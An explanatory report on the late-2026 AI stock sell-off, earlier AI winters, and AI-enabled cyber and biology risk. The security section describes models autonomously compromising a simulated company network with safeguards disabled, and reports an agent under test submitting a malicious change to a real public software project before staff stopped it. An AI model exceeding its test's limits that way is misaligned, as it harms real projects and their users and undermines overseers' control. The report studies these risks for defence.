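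Two days after the vote, the main index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4% in the same sell-off, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

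Smaller data-centre companies lost the most, with Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each falling more than 14%. The cost of insuring lenders against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record. A week later, another such company, Nscale, was in trouble because it had taken on too many commitments, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026).

In the same weeks, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. His resignation came amid reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The company's chair said the board did not intend to bring him back. Days later, on 23 November, the board reinstated him unanimously, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). President Trump had called for his return the day before.

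The worst week ended on 20 November. The Nasdaq, a stock index weighted towards technology companies, fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Its companies lost over $4 trillion in value. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, even though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

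Anthropic went public that same week and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares were priced at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell more than 8% the next day.

AI shares recovered at the end of the month, then fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.81% that day, after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and the software company Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) noted that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Anthropic's shares hardly moved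 and were still 45% above their original price, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. Investors therefore seem to have become more selective about which companies would make money from AI, rather than abandoning AI as a whole.

### Why share prices are a poor measure of AI progress

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future, reduced to allow for the wait and the risk. In a simple textbook formula,

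P = D / (r − g)

where P is the value of the company, D is the cash it can pay its owners next year, g is the yearly growth of that cash, and r is the return investors demand. If D is $10 billion, g is 6% and r is 10%, the company is worth $250 billion. If r rises to 11%, the value drops to $200 billion, although the company's prospects have not changed. For a company growing at 8%, the same rise in r cuts the value from $500 billion to $333 billion. Higher interest rates push up r, so they hurt fast-growing companies most.

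*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes the November fall as a judgment on how companies finance AI, not on AI itself. The evidence mostly supports that reading. Interest rates, an election and a scandal at one company are weak evidence of whether models are improving. On 20 November, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week, METR published its estimate that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

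OpenAI's revenue is more relevant, because it depends on what customers will pay for. At the end of November, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and preferred an Anthropic model for coding. Google and Amazon had also just released models that users liked. Customers seem more likely to have moved to competitors than to have lost interest in AI generally, but two months of informal figures from one private company aren't enough to be sure.

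### Revenue, losses and promises to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

The company had an operating loss of $567 million, only about 3% of its revenue, after a profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

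Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry than its losses. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, more than the company now takes in. It can afford them if its revenue keeps growing quickly for another year or two, but not if growth stops soon.

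OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. But it is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. Funding has become harder to get for some AI companies, though Anthropic has just received more than ever.

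Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, which makes the risks harder to see. If it invests $10 billion in a company that borrows another $10 billion and spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $20 billion, half of which is its own money. If that customer then fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a buyer. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

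The large cloud companies are much richer, but most of the American ones now spend more than their businesses bring in, according to a European Central Bank review reported by Croucher. The bank cites forecasts that the biggest technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. It warns that a boom built on debt can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy, though it acknowledges that profits have so far broadly matched expectations.

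The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". When lenders can't tell who owes money to whom, one company's failure can make them stop lending to sound companies too.

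Many professional investors share these doubts. In a Bank of America survey, the share of fund managers who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said they were investing too little by 38 percentage points. The survey measures mood and does not show when, or whether, the investment will fail.

### Marcus's prediction of a financial dud

Gary Marcus has predicted financial disappointment for longer than almost anyone. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023, he asked whether the industry's revenue, then rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, would ever justify its valuations. He argued that programmers would keep using the tools but that most other customers would become discouraged, because the models invented facts and nobody knew how to prevent it. He also doubted that OpenAI could justify its $29 billion valuation.

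On 13 November 2026, Marcus wrote that recent share prices "sure look like a bubble popping to me". Nvidia had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%. He admitted that inflated valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he declared the bubble all but finished. His main reasons were that Nvidia would stop financing its customers and that AI companies had no lasting technical advantage over each other, so they could not charge enough to make a profit.

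In 2023 Marcus correctly warned that OpenAI would lose its lead and that companies would fight price wars, but he underestimated demand. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in well over $100 billion a year, more than 200 times the industry's 2023 revenue if that was $500 million. Programming, which he thought was far too small a market to support the valuations of the time, has become one of the most valuable uses of AI.

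Marcus's timing has also been poor. He had declared the bubble over in an earlier post, and eleven days after the 2023 post he was already writing in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?* that it was "not obvious I am wrong". At other times he has expected a collapse "sooner or later". A prediction without a date will often come true eventually. If a boom has a 25% chance of ending in a crash each year, the chance of a crash is 58% within three years and 94% within ten.

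The November posts may still prove correct, but events have not matched them so far. Huang has returned, replacing the interim chief executive whom Marcus expected to cut back Nvidia's deals, although the company does plan to be more careful. Marcus wrote that Anthropic had hoped to be worth $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but within about two weeks investors valued it at more than $2 trillion.

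### Three earlier collapses in funding

AI has lost its funding before, in periods that researchers call "AI winters".

The first concerned machine translation. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. The Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert predicted practical translation in important fields within three to five years, and the US government spent about $20 million on the work. But translation requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but the programs had no such information. In 1966 a committee of experts known as ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human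 translation and cost twice as much. American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI research for the Science Research Council. Scientists had written to him that machines with all-purpose intelligence were possible in the 1980s. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a ten-step plan has 10 billion. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities until the government started a large computing programme in 1983.

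The third collapse was commercial. "Expert systems" stored a specialist's knowledge as thousands of if-then rules, and their sellers promised to make scarce expertise available to every company. Some worked well. XCON, which chose the parts for customers' computer orders, saved the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars a year. By the mid-1980s, companies were spending about $1 billion a year on AI. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

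Around 1987, ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less, and the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within about a year. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers because they failed on cases their rules did not cover, and staff had to keep rewriting the rules as products and procedures changed. The American military's research agency cut its AI funding too, and investor interest stayed low until at least the mid-1990s.

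### Does the comparison hold?

The first two AI winters are weak precedents. Governments paid for almost all of the research then, so one critical report could end it, and the systems had failed to do what their supporters promised. Today's companies have many paying customers, and capabilities are still growing quickly.

The third is closer, because expert systems also had real customers and some of them saved money. Lisp machines failed when a cheaper product could do the same job. Companies that sell the most advanced models face a similar risk from cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A price war would hurt sellers far more than users, and it could even speed up diffusion while causing a financial disappointment.

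Revenue doesn't rule out a crash, however. Some of today's customers are probably start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money and would stop if it ran out. Telecom companies in the late 1990s also had real customers, but they spent heavily on new networks and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up, and other companies used the cables. The economist Carlota Perez found that earlier technological revolutions each had a bubble and a crash, and left behind infrastructure such as railways (Fortune, 2025).

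AI chips left over from the boom would lose their value faster than railways or cables. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, a chip left idle for five years would compete with new ones that offer 7.6 times as much computing per dollar. The buildings and electricity connections would keep their value longer.

### How less money would slow AI progress

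A funding collapse would first reduce orders for chips and data centres. Computing power would then grow more slowly, and AI companies would have to divide it between customers, training and experiments. They would probably put customers first, because customers provide their income. Training runs would shrink or stop growing. Researchers would run fewer experiments and so find better algorithms more slowly, and they would have less computing power for the agents that now speed up their work. A crash could therefore weaken recursive self-improvement just as AI had begun to contribute to it.

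Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) give a rough idea of the delay. At those rates, effective computing power grows about 127-fold in two years. The next table shows how long the same gain would take if spending stopped growing or fell. The spending cuts and the slower rates for algorithms are invented.

| Change in spending | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed for the same gain |
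|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 3 times | 2.0 |
| Stops growing | 3 times | 3.2 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 3 times | 3.7 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 2 times | 5.0 |
| Falls by 90%, then stays flat | 1.5 times | 8.8 |

Halving the budget once adds only about half a year to the delay from flat spending. Slower progress in algorithms adds more, because its effect compounds every year. Only the last row resembles an AI winter, and it may be too optimistic, since it assumes chips keep improving at the same rate after chip makers lose most of their sales.

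A 90% cut seems very unlikely while revenue stays near its present level. Anthropic's operating loss is so small that it could roughly break even by cutting spending modestly, and the money from its share sale would pay for about two years of computing at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. Without new investors, it could keep training models but could not keep quadrupling its spending each year. A financial crash would therefore most likely cause a slowdown of a few years, as in the middle rows of the table, rather than a capability plateau.

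### What would continue after a crash

Existing models would remain, and people who had downloaded open-weight ones could keep running them whatever happened to the developers. When a data-centre company goes bankrupt, its creditors sell or rent out the chips, so the surviving AI companies could get computing power more cheaply. Google could still pay for research with its advertising income. Businesses would keep learning how to use the systems they already have.

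Research continued through the earlier winters too. In 1989, as the expert-systems market was collapsing, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used such networks to read cheques. Training took three days on a single workstation. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers without large budgets could not repeat that, but they could still test new ideas on small models.

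Rivalry between countries would also make a long AI winter less likely. Britain revived its AI funding in 1983 largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, and the United States and China now compete over AI much more intensely than Britain and Japan did.

Any slowdown would take time to appear. Companies will train most of the models they release in 2027 on chips they have already bought or ordered, and the construction delays that UBS described would mainly affect capacity due in 2028. Strong new models that year would therefore not show that the fall in funding was harmless.

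## Computer security and biology: can uneven systems still cause sudden harm?

A plateau would leave today's models in use, so even people who expect AI to disappoint need to know whether those models can cause sudden harm. The models still choose research directions badly, and without help they fail most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. These weaknesses would rule out sudden harm only if causing it required something the models do badly.

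### A break-in on a simulated network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in an earlier test, but it left none in this one. Each model had to plan and carry out the whole intrusion without human help. The costs in the table come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

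| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it compromised the network | Median cost of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released in July) | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail on others. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

Several conditions limit what the test can establish:

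- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. They had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. That meant fewer ways in, but also less to navigate.

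The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can compromise a well-built network once they have some access and nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they could enter a live company from outside, stay hidden and do lasting damage. The institute plans to test those two starting points separately.

It also says the result is "a floor, not a ceiling" and supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the top level of the company's risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

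### How steady progress produces a jump

Steady improvement can look like a sudden leap from no successes to only successes within months. This can happen when many steps must all succeed, because small errors add up as they do in long puzzles. The institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, had 32 steps. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability q³².

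| Success at each step | Success over 32 steps | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 2% |
| 90% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | Almost certain |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In this simple model, the completion rate doubles when the success rate at each step rises from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

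Tests of single skills support this. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain is large, but much smaller than the change from none to all. The spring results had the same pattern. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, the second model to finish The Last Ones, solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

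Compounding may not be the whole explanation. The institute saw both Astra models treat the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier tests. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the contrast depends partly on the budget. People who track only whether a model completes the whole task will get little warning. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

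The last column of the table is the main reason to doubt that unreliable systems are safe. An attacker may need to succeed only once, unlike an employer, who wants an agent that succeeds nearly every time. Twenty attempts at $168 each cost $3,360.

This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, but defenders can change that. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each step, an intruder gets through 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. At 10% per step, that falls to 3%. Even modest monitoring is valuable to a defender because its effect compounds over many steps, as a small gain in an attacker's skill does. Zero Energy had nobody monitoring for intruders.

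### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on the other side comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

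Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did well on biology benchmarks, so this is another case where good test scores did not carry over to real work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users came to see the models as less helpful during the study.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a cut of about three quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 stages. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) is also consistent with no effect. The fairest reading is that AI helped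 these novices modestly but seldom got them to the end.

That finding is now dated, because the trial ended in August 2025 and the models often gave participants wrong technical details, which later models probably do less often. Other obstacles may have changed less, because a beginner still needs steady hands, practice and time. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have those skills and might gain either more or less than beginners from the same advice.

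### What attackers have done so far

If AI made attacks much easier, the effect should appear in records of real attacks. Security researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared register, and the firm VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of those that attackers have used. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Yet attackers had used only about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as in the first half of the year.

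This counts against the fear that attackers will exploit every new flaw. Garrity (2026), of VulnCheck, also found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and overhyped.

But the total has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) notes that the share has actually fallen from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, yet the number of exploited flaws has still risen. VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025 and had reached 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November. Only 495 of those 1,363 are from the first half of the year, so either the monthly pace of exploitation more than doubled after June or the two figures use different counting rules.

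Other counts also rose. Google's researchers found 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that additions to the US government's list grew 37% in a year.

The percentage is a poor measure of danger. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if software is no less secure. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate this percentage. Exploited flaws also differ in reach, since one may affect a small website and another thousands of companies.

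Exploitation also lags behind discovery. For flaws that attackers did use, the median delay was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so many of the flaws published this autumn have not had time to appear in the catalogue. Garrity's detailed data stop in June, before even GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and cover attackers with much weaker tools than the Astra models.

More recent reports are less reassuring. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. The observation does not show how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, so it is better evidence that attackers have adopted AI than that total harm has grown.

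### Ability, harm and takeover

A sudden harmful event requires more to go wrong than a sudden gain in AI ability, and an AI takeover requires more still.

| Event | What it needs | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt gain in ability | Enough improvement in separate skills for a long task to succeed | The Zero Energy results |
| Abrupt harmful event | A person who wants to cause harm, or an agent that exceeds its instructions; working access to the model; a vulnerable target; damage that outruns the response | More AI-assisted attacks, but no catastrophe |
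| Takeover | AI systems that pursue goals of their own, escape correction, secure the resources to keep running and defeat human opposition for good | No attempt of this kind; some agents have acted outside their tests |

Being able to cause sudden harm doesn't give a group a reason to do so. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A criminal gang that wants a ransom has reason to keep its victims in business, but a government preparing for war may not. Attacks on essential services are also more worrying than attacks on a company's files. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system.

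Even a severe attack would usually fall short of a sudden catastrophe. To kill large numbers of people, a cyberattack would have to do much more than compromise one network. It would have to disable essential services over a wide area for longer than manual operation, spare equipment and outside help could make up for.

A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* requires much more still. The AI Security Institute reports that in July, an agent it was testing submitted a malicious change to a real public software project, and that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related tests. The incident is evidence that an agent can cause trouble outside its test and that people can catch it. It is weak evidence about a system with its own goals, because the institute had disabled the model's filters and was testing it for dangerous abilities.

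### The case for defences, and its limits

Sceptics can argue that society doesn't have to make AI harmless if it can block most attacks and recover from the rest. The NCSC says that good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also says that current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Software makers can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Hinton reports that Cisco's security researchers expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. If AI capabilities plateaued, defenders could work through a fixed set of weaknesses without stronger models continually finding more.

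Safeguards provide further protection. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through, so persistent users could eventually get help unless OpenAI also detects and blocks them.

Layers of defence work best when they fail independently. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through. But if all three depend on the same faulty software, one flaw can defeat them together and let 20% through. Many organisations also use the same products, so their defences can fail at the same time, and this could turn a series of ordinary break-ins into an abrupt event.

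Safeguards also work only on models that a company controls. The AI Security Institute warns that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can permanently remove its safeguards, so the institute regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The Decoder reported that open-weight models had matched the cyber performance that leading models had reached four months earlier. If that lag holds, models as capable as the Astra pair could be available without safeguards in the first half of 2027.

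Slow diffusion makes this deadline harder to meet because it delays defenders more than attackers, even though it is usually a reason to expect gradual change. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that AI will favour attackers for now because autonomous defences are too immature to rely on (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Garrity expects defenders to gain more. Both could be right about different groups, since large software makers can fix flaws quickly, but a hospital or a small firm may take months to install the fixes.

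The argument from resilience is also stronger in computer security than in biology, because a company can restore its files from a backup but nobody can undo deaths from an epidemic. The laboratory trial therefore matters more than its small size suggests, and repeating it with current models would be more useful than another year of biology benchmarks.
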